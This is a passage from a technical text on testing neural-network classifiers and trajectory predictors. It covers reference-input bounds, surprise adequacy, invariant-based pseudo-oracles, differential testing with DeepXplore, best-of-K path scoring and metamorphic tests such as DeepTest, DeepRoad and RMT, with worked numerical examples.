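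The results in the concolic paper show how much this matters. Sun and colleagues tested one network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, and another trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They set b at 0.3 for the largest change and at 100 for the number of changed pixels. When they generated inputs to activate as many neurons as possible, these shares of the inputs failed:

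| | Largest change (b = 0.3) | Changed pixels (b = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 13.93% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.79% | 5.59% |

The MNIST network looks far worse under one distance measure than under the other. The choice of measure may not be the only cause, because the tool also used a different search method for each.

The reference set gives an upper limit for the bound b. Let D be the distance between the two closest references with different labels. If b is less than D/2, no image can be within b of references from two classes, because two references within b of the same image are at most 2b apart. For example, if the most similar 30 and 80 signs in a set of sign images 32 pixels wide differ in 40 pixels, b should be at most 19 changed pixels.

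Even this limit may be too generous. A few added pixels can close the open side of a 3, so people might start to read an 8 well before the halfway point. It's worth checking this by showing people a sample of images at the limit. It also helps to report failures by distance, as Sun and colleagues did, instead of as one total, because a classifier that changes its answer when a pixel value moves by 1/255 has a more serious problem than one that changes it only near 0.3.

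### Where the rule gives the wrong verdict

Suppose the tester of the sign classifier has only the 30 sign as a reference and uses the concolic paper's bound of 100 pixels. Changing 40 pixels can turn that reference into a perfect 80 sign. Because the only nearby reference has the expected output "30", the test fails a classifier that correctly outputs "80" and passes one that wrongly outputs "30". The tester's single mistake, using a bound that spans a true class boundary, causes both a false alarm and a missed fault.

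This problem gets worse as classifiers improve. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) distinguishes changes that preserve an input's true class from changes that alter it, and analyses an artificial task with one strongly informative feature and many weak ones. A classifier that relies on the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs, yet small changes to those features push it below 1%. To fool a classifier that relies on the strong feature, an attacker has to change that feature, which can also change the correct class. So when large changes are allowed, a larger share of a robust classifier's apparent failures may be inputs whose true class has changed.

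The rule can also give the wrong result when b is small. Both papers compare the network's output on the new input with its output on the reference, rather than with the reference's label. If the network classifies a photograph of a cyclist as "pedestrian" and does the same for every slightly altered copy, all the copies pass.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled references and makes 10 altered copies of each. The network misclassifies 50 of the references, which have 500 copies in total. If it repeats its error on 450 of those copies and classifies the other 50 correctly, the rule passes the 450 wrong outputs and fails the 50 correct ones. Comparing the outputs with the labels would reverse all 500 results.

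Comparing with labels also has a drawback, because a wrong label causes a false alarm for every correctly classified copy. A sensible procedure is to run the network on the references first, check each disagreement between output and label, and correct any wrong labels. The tester can then count the network's real errors separately and generate copies only from references that the network classifies correctly.

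### Comparing activations with the training data

Pixel distances are a crude measure of resemblance, so some researchers compare neuron outputs inside the network instead. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for every training input. They call the outputs for each input its activation trace. The "surprise" of a new input measures how unusual its trace is compared with the training traces. Every training input thus serves as a reference, but the comparison gives a score, not the correct output for the new input.

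Their distance-based version applies to classifiers. It first finds the nearest training trace to which the network gave the same class as the new input. It then finds the training trace of any other class that is nearest to that one:

surprise = (distance from the new trace to the nearest trace of its class) / (distance from that trace to the nearest trace of another class).

Suppose there are only two neurons, a new image has the trace (4, 5), and the network outputs "stop sign". The nearest stop-sign trace is (1, 1), which is 5 away. The nearest trace of another class to (1, 1) is (7, 9), which is 10 away. The surprise is 5/10 = 0.5, and the image's trace lies halfway between those two traces. An image with the trace (1, 2) would score only 0.1.

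The likelihood-based version estimates how dense the training traces are around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density. A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and 0.0001 gives 9.2. This version doesn't need classes, so it also works for networks that output a number or, in principle, a path.

Kim and colleagues found that classifiers were less accurate on the more surprising images in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. They also used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well surprise separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so chance is 50%. When calculated from all neurons, the distance-based measure of surprise reached 97% to 99% on MNIST but only 72% to 93% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

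The choice of layer can ruin the result. Kim and colleagues compared four layers of the MNIST network. For one attack, likelihood-based surprise scored 99.61% with traces from the third layer and 37.96% with traces from the fourth, the last hidden layer. At 37.96%, the adversarial images look less surprising than the ordinary ones. A tester without examples of the failures they are looking for has no obvious way to choose the right layer.

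In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) trained the same MNIST network 100 times from different random starts. On average, the distance-based version scored 0.97 on adversarial images and 0.84 on images with more realistic damage, such as altered contrast. The likelihood-based version scored 0.92 and 0.78, and its score on adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 between training runs. They advise computing it on several independently trained networks. They also cut the time the distance-based version needs to process 10,000 images on a laptop from nearly five minutes to 13 seconds. This matters because the calculation compares each new input with the whole training set.

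These scores measure whether surprise separates altered images from unaltered ones. Weiss and colleagues deliberately ignored whether the network had classified an image correctly. A network can classify an altered image correctly, so detecting one does not necessarily reveal a failure. A wrong answer can also come with low surprise. For example, if a network has learned to treat cargo bikes as motorcycles, a new cargo bike may produce a trace in the middle of the motorcycle traces and so have low surprise.

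Surprise is therefore more useful for choosing which images a person should label than for deciding which outputs are wrong. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) summarises the advice as choosing inputs that are surprising, but not too surprising. Researchers still use surprise for this purpose. The test selection method *MetaSel* (2025) includes both versions among its baselines, along with a third that uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training traces vary in each direction. However, Weiss and colleagues found that newer techniques had generally outperformed surprise in studies that used it as a baseline.

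There is little evidence on recurrent networks. Kim and colleagues tested Chauffeur, a driving model that combines a convolutional network with an LSTM to predict steering angles. The altered road images with the highest surprise scores were also the hardest for a person to make out, so a high score may just indicate a bad test image. Their coverage measurements on Chauffeur used traces from a convolutional layer, so those results don't show whether the state of the recurrent part would be informative.

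### Pseudo-oracles built from invariants

A pseudo-oracle is an automatic stand-in for a test oracle. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, build one from invariants, rules that flag an output as a probable failure. Their tool, DNN-OS, uses three kinds:

- Data invariants are patterns in the input that go with failures, such as certain pixels always having certain values. A program extracts them from the training data.
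- Model invariants are similar patterns in the outputs of the network's neurons.
- Domain invariants come from people who know how the system will be used. For example, if the limit is 50 km/h and the car is already driving at 50, an output of "accelerate" is a failure.

Guerriero and colleagues tested DNN-OS on handwritten digits. They imagined that users enter digits in three forms. One form accepts only 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, another only 1, 4 and 7, and the third only 2 and 5. An output counts as a failure if it is a digit the form doesn't accept. They ran eight rounds with 1,000 unlabelled images each. From the fourth round on, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 to simulate a change in what the inputs mean. They compared DNN-OS with SelfChecker, a pseudo-oracle that relies on the network's internal layers.

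| Round | True accuracy (SelfChecker run) | SelfChecker's estimate | True accuracy (DNN-OS run) | DNN-OS's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, before the swap | 86.0% | 87.9% | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| 4, after the swap | 70.0% | 86.8% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 69.2% | 86.7% | 89.4% | 85.1% |

SelfChecker did not detect the drop. DNN-OS detected it, which triggered human labelling and retraining in rounds 4, 5 and 6. The network's accuracy was still 72.6% in round 5 but reached 88.8% in round 7, after training on the images labelled in those three rounds.

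The experiment suited DNN-OS unusually well, though. The domain invariants were bound to catch the swap of 2 and 7 because those digits belong to different forms, but they would have missed a swap of 1 and 7, which share a form. An accurate overall estimate also doesn't show that the individual verdicts are right, because false alarms and missed faults can cancel out. In the third round, DNN-OS underestimated the accuracy by 3.5 points, so it must have raised at least 35 false alarms per 1,000 images on average. Guerriero and colleagues warn that pseudo-oracles typically produce many false alarms.

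A domain invariant adds information that the training data lacks. In Tempe, such a rule could have flagged any forecast that an object would stand still when its measured position had been moving steadily across the road, whatever class the system had assigned to it.

### Comparing two models

Differential testing replaces the reference input with a reference model. The tester gives the same input to two or more models built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), the term "pseudo-oracle" originally referred to this practice, which goes back to at least 1982. The method requires a second model of decent quality, but no labels or nearby input.

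Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks and added a search for inputs that cause disagreement. DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled image, the seed, to which all the models give the same class. It picks one model at random and changes the image step by step to increase

(the other models' total confidence in the original class) − λ₁ × (the chosen model's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated).

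The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The neuron term is meant to make the tests more varied. If three models each have a confidence of 0.9, λ₁ = 1 and the neuron term is left out, the value starts at 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If darkening the image then changes the other models' confidence to 0.8 and 0.85 and the chosen model's to 0.3, the value rises to 1.35. The search stops when the chosen model's output differs from the others'.

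To keep the images realistic, Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change: lightening or darkening the whole image, covering part of it with a rectangle, or adding small black patches that resemble dirt on the lens. These limits don't always work. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people could not recognise some of the digits that DeepXplore produced.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, including three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images. From 2,000 seed images per model, their program, DeepXplore, found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for the steering networks and between 1,969 and 1,996 for three well-known photograph classifiers. In one steering case, a network steered left on a road image but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The program keeps altering an image until the models disagree, so these counts show that disagreement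 is easy to produce but are not failure rates.

*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that a disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. With three or more models, the tester can take a majority vote, as Pei and colleagues did to label new training images. But voting doesn't help when most of the models make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that DeepXplore can't find an error that all the models share, but they thought this was unlikely to matter because people usually build and train their networks independently.

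That is hard to accept for their own driving experiment, where all three networks were variations on one design and learned from the same recordings. If those recordings contain no snow, all three may fail in snow in the same way. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) report, without giving counts, that comparing models missed some wrong outputs because every model made the same error, and also flagged some correct outputs. They add that the same experts often build the competing models and repeat their own mistakes. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* raises the same concern about conventional programs, citing Knight and Leveson (1986).

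When a tester compares a new classifier with an existing one, errors they share can go undetected. Suppose each makes 500 errors on the same 10,000 images. On 300 images they make the same error, and on the rest at most one of them is wrong. The comparison then misses 300 of the new classifier's 500 errors.

| | Images | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,300 | pass |
| Only the new classifier wrong | 200 | alarm |
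| Only the existing classifier wrong | 200 | alarm |
| Both wrong in the same way | 300 | pass |

The comparison raises 400 alarms, half of them caused by the existing classifier's errors, and misses 300 of the new classifier's 500 errors. The new classifier is wrong on 3.1% of the 9,600 images that pass, compared with 5% of all images before the test, so a pass adds only a little confidence. If the errors were independent, the two classifiers would both be wrong on only about 25 images (5% of 5% of 10,000).

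If the tester adds a third classifier that makes the same 300 errors and another 200 of its own, a majority vote correctly attributes every alarm to the classifier that made the error, but the 300 shared errors remain hidden. Training the third classifier on different data would probably help more than training it on the same data with a different design.

Disagreements are also harder to find when the models are too similar. Pei and colleagues compared two versions of a small digit classifier whose training sets differed by one image, and DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it found one after 257 steps on average.

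Differential testing works best when the second model is known to lack the suspected fault. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines had the label "1". They generated images that the clean model classified as "9" and the other as "1", then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

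### The recorded future as a reference

For a path predictor, the reference is a recorded track, and the tester measures the ADE and FDE between the forecast and the recorded continuation. If the test alters the past positions, the recorded continuation may no longer fit them. Even if the past positions are unaltered, a large error doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, as with the pedestrians at the kerb.

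Suppose that of every 100 cars approaching a junction at the same speed and in the same position, 70 go straight on and 30 turn left. After three seconds, a car that went straight is at (30, 0) metres and a car that turned left is at (15, 15). If a predictor offers both paths and the recorded car went straight, the left-turn path has a final displacement error (FDE) of about 21.2 m. Yet that path was sensible to offer and would be useful to a planner.

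A recording shows that the recorded path was possible. If a predictor outputs no path near it, that is at least some evidence against the predictor. The recording does not count against the other predicted paths, because a car can take only one path.

Best-of-K scoring allows for this by counting only the error of the path closest to the recording. Mean scoring averages the errors of all K paths. The two methods can rank predictors in opposite orders. Suppose predictor A outputs three paths, ending at (30, 0), (15, 15) and, for a right turn that none of the cars takes, (15, −15). Predictor B outputs three straight paths, ending at (28, 0), (30, 0) and (32, 0). The table gives their average FDE over the 100 cars.

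| | Cars that go straight | Cars that turn left | All 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best of 3 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| B, best of 3 | 0 m | 19.8 m | 6.0 m |
| A, mean of 3 | 14.1 m | 17.1 m | 15.0 m |
| B, mean of 3 | 1.3 m | 21.2 m | 7.3 m |

Best-of-3 makes A look perfect, including its useless right turn. Mean scoring prefers B, which never anticipates a left turn.

A program can also score well on best-of-K by guessing. Without using the past track, it could place six endpoints 3.5 m apart across a junction 21 m wide. One of them would always be within 1.75 m of the car's sideways position, and the other five could lead through a wall without affecting the score. Tests that use best-of-K should therefore also examine the other K − 1 paths.

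Weighting each path's error by the predictor's confidence can favour an overconfident predictor over one whose probabilities are exactly right. If a predictor correctly gives 70% to going straight and 30% to turning left, its average weighted FDE is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 21.2, or about 8.9 m. A predictor that puts 100% on going straight gets a lower error of 0.3 × 21.2, or about 6.4 m.

The Argoverse 2 leaderboard instead adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the best FDE, where p is the predictor's confidence in the closest path. If that path ends 1 m off, the score is 1.01 at 90% confidence and 1.81 at 10%. This penalizes low confidence in the closest path, but the score still doesn't depend on where the other paths lead.

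A tester can check predicted probabilities directly by using many recordings together. Suppose a predictor gives a 30% chance of a left turn in 1,000 separate cases. If that probability is right, about 300 of those cars should turn left, and the count will usually be within about 29 of that number. A count of 310 would therefore be consistent with the prediction, while 450 would show that the predictor underestimates left turns, although the tester still couldn't say which individual forecasts were wrong.

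The tester could also use several recordings as references for one forecast. They could collect the recorded tracks through the junction whose past positions stay within 1 m of the test track, and accept any predicted path that ends within 2 m of one of their continuations. This is the nearest-reference rule again, with the same difficulty in choosing b. A bound of 10 cm may leave no references, while 3 m would mix cars from neighbouring lanes. The test would still raise false alarms for rare but possible manoeuvres.

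Comparing two predictors doesn't avoid the problem. If one forecasts a left turn and the other a straight path, both may be reasonable.

### Checks that need no recording

Some forecasts are implausible whatever the road user does next. Checks for such forecasts work like domain invariants, and a tester can apply them to every path a predictor outputs, including the five out of six that don't count toward a best-of-K score.

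An off-road check compares each of a vehicle's predicted positions with a map of the drivable area. It's best to check the vehicle's whole outline, because a car's centre can be on the road while two of its wheels are on the pavement. Real drivers sometimes leave the mapped road, for example to park in a driveway or make room for an ambulance, and maps go out of date. A single off-road path is therefore a reason to look closer, but a high rate is much stronger evidence of a fault in the predictor. If 1% of the recorded tracks leave the mapped road and 6% of the predicted paths do, the predictor has a problem.

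A collision check tests whether the predicted outlines of two road users overlap at the same moment, and it can miss a collision if the time step is too long. For example, two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s. One is 20 m from the crossing point and the other 25 m, and each is 4.5 m long and 1.9 m wide. Their outlines overlap only between about 2.2 and 2.3 seconds from now. Checking every tenth of a second detects the collision, but checking every half second misses it because the overlap falls between the checks at 2.0 and 2.5 seconds.

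The tester also has to know which paths belong together. If a predictor handles each of two cars separately and outputs six paths for each, there are 36 combinations, and some will collide because they combine alternatives that would never happen together. An overlap is a contradiction only if the predictor outputs the two paths as parts of the same future. Even then the prediction could be correct, because collisions happen, and the planner may need a forecast that another driver will fail to brake. As with the off-road check, the overall rate of overlaps is more informative than a single case.

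A third check uses the vehicle's physical limits. A car that follows a curve of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 10 m/s on a radius of 5 m, that is 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary tyres can provide, so a tester can reject that path without a recording.

All these checks can pass a badly wrong forecast. In Tempe, the system repeatedly predicted that the woman would stand still. That prediction breaks no speed or acceleration limit, and a person standing in a neighbouring lane doesn't overlap with anyone.

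## Metamorphic tests of visual classifiers

A metamorphic test lets a team check a visual classifier on photographs that nobody has labelled.

Suppose a team has 1,000 unlabelled photographs from its own front camera and wants to know whether its sign classifier copes with dim light. The test has five steps:

1. Choose source images from the stated operating conditions, with signs of every class at various distances.
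2. Apply the change. Here a program multiplies every pixel value by 0.6.
3. Run the classifier on both versions of each photograph and record the classes and scores.
4. Compare the outputs within the tolerance. The class should stay the same, and the team has decided to accept at most 2 changed classes in 1,000.
5. Sort the violations by looking at each pair of images that broke the relation.

Suppose the class changes in 23 pairs, and a reviewer sorts them as follows.

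| Finding | Pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could read the sign in the darkened image | 5 | false alarm |
| Right class before, wrong class after | 12 | error in the follow-up output |
| Wrong class before, right class after | 4 | error in the source output |
| Two different wrong classes | 2 | error in both outputs |

Without the false alarms, 18 violations remain in 995 pairs, about nine times the tolerance. The reviewer only had to look at 23 pairs instead of labelling 1,000 photographs. But nobody has checked the 977 pairs that passed, and the classifier may have made the same mistake on both images in some of them.

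### Exact relations

Some metamorphic relations are exact, meaning they hold for every correct implementation of a classifier, however badly trained, so a violation reveals a programming error. Others are approximate and describe how a good model should behave. The dim-light relation is usually approximate, and a violation could come from poor training, an unreadable image or an unreasonable tolerance.

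Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, looked for programming errors. An ordinary misclassification doesn't prove that there is one, because nobody expects a classifier to be right every time. They tested a 32-layer convolutional network, ResNet-32, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Its program normalises each image before the network processes it:

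new value = (old value − mean of the image) / standard deviation of the image.

For example, normalisation turns the pixel values 10, 20 and 30, which have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.16, into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the pixel values to 20, 40 and 60 also doubles the mean and the standard deviation, so the normalised values stay the same. The output must therefore stay the same if the tester multiplies all pixel values by a positive constant or normalises the image beforehand. Both relations are exact, and a tester can check them on a trained network.

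The dim-light test is therefore useless for a network with this kind of normalisation. Multiplying all pixel values by 0.6 can't change the class, apart from rounding effects, even if the classifier fails on real photographs taken at dusk. Testers should find out how the software prepares an image before they choose how to alter it.

Dwarakanath and colleagues also used two relations that require retraining. One rearranges the red, green and blue channels in all training and test images, and the other rotates or flips all of them in the same way. The reasoning for the colour channels starts from the sum that the first layer computes for a pixel:

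red × w₁ + green × w₂ + blue × w₃.

Rearranging the colours and their weights in the same way leaves the sum unchanged, so a network with rearranged weights would give the same outputs. But training on the rearranged images may not produce those weights, because it starts from the same random weights and updates them differently. These two relations are therefore approximate. The team compared the test loss, a measure of classification error, between the variants and set a limit on its standard deviation.

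The team seeded bugs to find out which ones the relations catch. A tool made 459 versions of the program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. The team discarded versions that crashed, behaved the same as the original or only changed settings such as the learning rate, which left 16.

| Relation | Retraining needed | Bugs caught, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the colour channels | yes | 4 |
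| Rotate or flip all images | yes | 6 |
| Normalise the test image beforehand | no | 1 |
| Multiply the test image by a constant | no | 2 |
| All four together | | 8 |

The relations caught 50% of the bugs in the convolutional network. The paper's headline figure of 71% also includes a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier, on which the relations caught 12 bugs out of 12. Those 12 are six bugs counted twice, because each was tested in two configurations, and all six made the program read the labels from the wrong column.

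Even that figure depends on the limit for the two retraining relations. Dwarakanath and colleagues set it at 9 and note that any limit from 5 to 9 would have given the same count. But two of the detected bugs reached only 9.1, so a limit of 9.5 would have reduced the total to six. The tests missed all four bugs in the code that defines the network's architecture, because those bugs barely affected the outputs.

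Retraining is also slow. One run took about ten hours on a tenth of the data, and all 392 runs took 163 days of computing. The exact relations caught only two bugs, but they take minutes to check, so there is little reason to leave them out.

### Approximate relations and the choice of tolerance

Most metamorphic tests for driving use approximate relations. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) changed the brightness and contrast of camera images, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added fog and rain. It tested three networks that had finished second, third and sixth in a 2016 competition run by the online school Udacity.

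These networks steer a car, so they output an angle rather than a class, and the tester has to choose a tolerance in degrees. The violation counts therefore don't apply to classifiers. They also come from networks that are about ten years old, but testers of newer models face the same choices.

Requiring exactly the same angle in rain as in sunshine would raise many false alarms. Tian and colleagues instead accepted an output if

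(label − angle for the altered image)² ≤ λ × (mean squared error on the original images).

The label is the steering angle recorded for the original image, and the tester chooses λ. Because the rule uses a label, it is strictly speaking a reference-input test, although the paper calls it metamorphic.

Angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. The paper lists an error of 0.06 for the network Chauffeur. With λ = 5, the right-hand side is 0.3, so an angle can be off by √0.3 ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. Epoch, the least accurate of the three networks, has a listed error of 0.10, so its angles can be off by about 18 degrees. It's hard to see why a less accurate network should be allowed larger errors on the same road.

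The choice of λ has an enormous effect on the number of violations. The table gives totals for the three networks.

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

Raising λ from 1 to 5 removes almost 99% of the violations caused by simple changes but only half of those caused by fog. Of the 4,448 fog violations at λ = 5, 4,112 come from one network, Rambo.

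With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues found 6,339 violations, their main result, including 820 from combinations of changes. They reviewed the violations by hand and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was 8% for simple changes and below 1% for fog. Because they reviewed violations only at λ = 5, we can't tell how many false alarms a stricter tolerance would have raised, or how many real faults λ = 5 missed.

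The counts for simple changes also depend on a filter. Rotating an image by 30 degrees may also change the correct steering angle. To exclude such cases, Tian and colleagues counted a change only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its error on the originals (within 0.03 in the table above). This also excludes any harmless change that makes the network worse on nearly every image, which is the kind of fault a tester most needs to find. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by basing the permitted range on what people can recognise, which doesn't depend on the network's output.

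The violations can also be used as training data. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two thirds of their foggy and rainy images and tested it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the foggy images and from 0.13 to 0.07 on the rainy ones. The same image filters produced the training and test images, so this isn't evidence that the network would do better in real fog.

### Generated weather

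DeepTest simulated rain by drawing streaks over a dry scene. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that when a network fails on such an image, nobody can tell whether the network or the image is at fault. They generated more realistic weather with UNIT, a method that learns to translate between two collections of images, such as sunny and snowy roads, without needing photographs of the same road in both conditions.

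UNIT has an encoder and a decoder for each kind of weather. The encoders compress sunny and snowy images into codes in a shared format that describe the scene. To make a snowy version of a sunny photograph, the program compresses it with the sunny encoder and rebuilds it with the snowy decoder. During training, other networks learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the decoders to produce realistic images. Zhang and colleagues trained the system on sunny Udacity recordings and 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube.

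They then tested three steering networks from the Udacity competition and counted a violation whenever the steering angles for the generated and original images differed by more than a fixed tolerance.

| Network | Snow, more than 10° | Snow, more than 40° | Rain, more than 10° | Rain, more than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
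| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Whenever rain changed Autumn's steering angle by more than 10 degrees, it changed it by more than 40, so something must have gone badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use information from earlier in the drive. Another possible explanation is that Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between successive images. UNIT translates each image separately, so the generated rain may create motion that no real camera would record. If so, many of these violations are false alarms.

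Rwightman was the most stable of the three, although it had ranked below the other two in the competition. Stability alone isn't a reason to prefer it, because a network that always steered straight ahead would have no violations.

The paper shows examples of the generated images but doesn't report a study of how realistic people found them. Newer generators often use diffusion models, which make more convincing images but can still change the correct class. With the 2026 generator by Weissl and colleagues, a test that requires the class to stay the same could be invalid for about a fifth of the images. The lane-keeping experiments described earlier showed that repainting only the surroundings is safer. To test a sign classifier, a tester could leave the sign's pixels unchanged and generate new weather around it, although this wouldn't test signs covered in snow.

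### Why a consistently wrong classifier passes

Dwarakanath and colleagues' metamorphic relations require a classifier to assign the same class to an image and its altered version, "even if the class is wrong".

Whether the test exposes an error depends on how far the winning class's score is ahead of the next one. Suppose again that a classifier has learned to treat cargo bikes as motorcycles. For a photograph of a cargo bike, its scores are 6 for "motorcycle" and 2 for "cyclist", and darkening the photograph changes each score by at most 1. The output stays "motorcycle", so the test passes. For a photograph of an ordinary cyclist, the scores might be 3.2 for "cyclist" and 3.0 for "motorcycle". This output is right, but darkening the photograph can reverse the order and cause a violation. So a metamorphic test mostly finds outputs that are close to a tie. It can miss an error that the classifier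 has learned thoroughly from its training data, because the wrong class may be far ahead.

Like the sine program that always returns zero, a classifier that outputs "stop sign" for every image passes any metamorphic test that requires the output to stay the same, but fails one that requires it to change.

*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) combines both kinds of relation. (The first author is not the Tian of DeepTest.) The output should stay similar when the tester changes only the background, but it should change when the tester removes the object. Together, the relations test whether the classifier uses the object or its surroundings.

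Their program pastes the object onto new backgrounds or turns the background grey. To remove the object, it fills the area with a single colour or with pixels that match the surroundings. For each altered image, it compares the probability p and rank j of the correct class on the original with the new values p′ and j′. If neither p nor 1/j rises, the scores are

- background changed: (1 − (p − p′)/p) × (1 − (1/j − 1/j′))
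- object removed: ((p − p′)/p) × (1/j − 1/j′).

Any rise counts as no change. The program averages the scores for each kind of change and then takes the mean of the two averages. A result near 1 means the output depends on the object, and one near 0 means it depends on the background. The example below compares two imaginary classifiers that both rank "stop sign" first on the original photograph, with a probability of 0.8.

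| | Classifier that uses the sign | Classifier that uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| New background | probability 0.6, rank 1: score 0.75 | probability 0.2, rank 4: score 0.06 |
| Sign removed | probability 0.2, rank 4: score 0.56 | probability 0.76, rank 1: score 0 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.03 |

Tian and colleagues tested ten ImageNet classifiers with 38 such alterations. Among images whose correct class was in the classifier's top five, between 5.3% and 6.7%, depending on the classifier, had a probability of at least 0.5 but a score of 0.5 or less. For ten object detectors, the share was between 8.5% and 29.1%. Accuracy figures count all these outputs as correct.

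They also asked five students to judge a sample of such images, using a tool that highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output. More than three of the five students found the output problematic in 53.8% of cases with scores below 0.1, compared with 5.6% of cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The score therefore seems to help identify problematic outputs, although the study was small and the highlighting tool can be wrong.

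The alterations themselves probably cause some of the low scores. A stop sign filled in with grey can still look like an octagon, and a classifier that still outputs "stop sign" may be responding to that shape. The formula for removed objects also gives 0 whenever the class remains the top prediction, even if its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

Neither relation would reveal the mistake about cargo bikes. The classifier would still output "motorcycle" on a new background, and its output would change if the bike were removed. To find the mistake, the tester needs a label or a second model that doesn't make the same one.

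### Writing relations as traffic rules

DeepTest and DeepRoad have hard-coded metamorphic relations. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, wanted to let testers write their own in plain English. Their tool, RMT, accepts if-then rules, such as one requiring the car to slow down by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears at the roadside.

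RMT first splits the rule into its "if" and "then" parts. It compares the nouns with a list of things found in traffic, using a measure of similarity in meaning, so that "person" matches "pedestrian". It assigns the verb to one of three changes (add, remove or replace), and "appears" becomes "add". It turns the second part of the rule into a formula, here

(speed before − speed after) / speed before ≥ 30%.

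An image generator then makes the follow-up images. For this rule, it pastes a pedestrian, cut from another photograph, at the edge of the road.

Deng and colleagues tested three convolutional networks that predict a car's speed or steering angle. RMT produced 3,846 follow-up images from 942 road images and seven rules. The table shows how often each network broke five of the rules.

| Change and expected effect | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
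|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian: slow down | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Add a pedestrian: slow down by at least 30% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Remove the lane lines: same steering angle | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Replace buildings with trees: same steering angle | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |
| Turn day into night: slow down | 93.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |

The first row counts any reduction in speed as a pass, however small, which makes VGG16 and ResNet101 look fairly cautious around pedestrians. When Deng and colleagues required a reduction of at least 10%, ResNet101's violation rate rose from 12.8% to 88.9%. In about three quarters of the image pairs, therefore, it slowed down by less than 10%, which is weak evidence that it had recognised a hazard.

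The rules themselves can be wrong. Another of the seven rules requires the car to slow down when a speed limit sign appears, but a car already below the limit does not need to. Nor does a car moving slowly in traffic need to reduce its speed by another 30% for every pedestrian on the pavement.

To check the violations, Deng and colleagues asked 64 people on Mechanical Turk to rate 345 image pairs along with VGG16's predictions. They excluded raters with less than a year of driving experience. On a scale from 1 to 7, the images with added pedestrians and signs scored about 6 for realism, and those with buildings replaced by trees scored about 4.7.

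The raters also judged whether the prediction for the altered image was reasonable. If the violations were real errors, the raters should have given them low ratings. For most rules, the median rating for violations was 6, so they generally found the flagged predictions reasonable. The exceptions were the rules on trees and night, with averages of about 4 and 5.

Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the raters saw the violations as likely errors, which their data don't support well. They acknowledge that the sample contained very few violations of some rules, only 5.36% of the pairs for the two pedestrian rules in the table. Judging by the ratings, many violations may instead have been false alarms, or raters may not be able to judge a speed easily from a single photograph.

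RMT's parser can only handle changes and objects that its developers anticipated. A large language model could interpret more varied sentences and draft rules from a driver's handbook. That would save much of the work of writing relations, but a person would still have to check each rule for exceptions like the speed limit sign. With hundreds of generated rules, that check could easily become the slowest step.

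For a classifier or detector, the rules would refer to classes instead of speeds. For example, if a pedestrian appears at the roadside, the detector should report one more pedestrian. This output is easier to judge than a driving decision because it doesn't depend on how fast the car was going.

### Comparing several follow-up images

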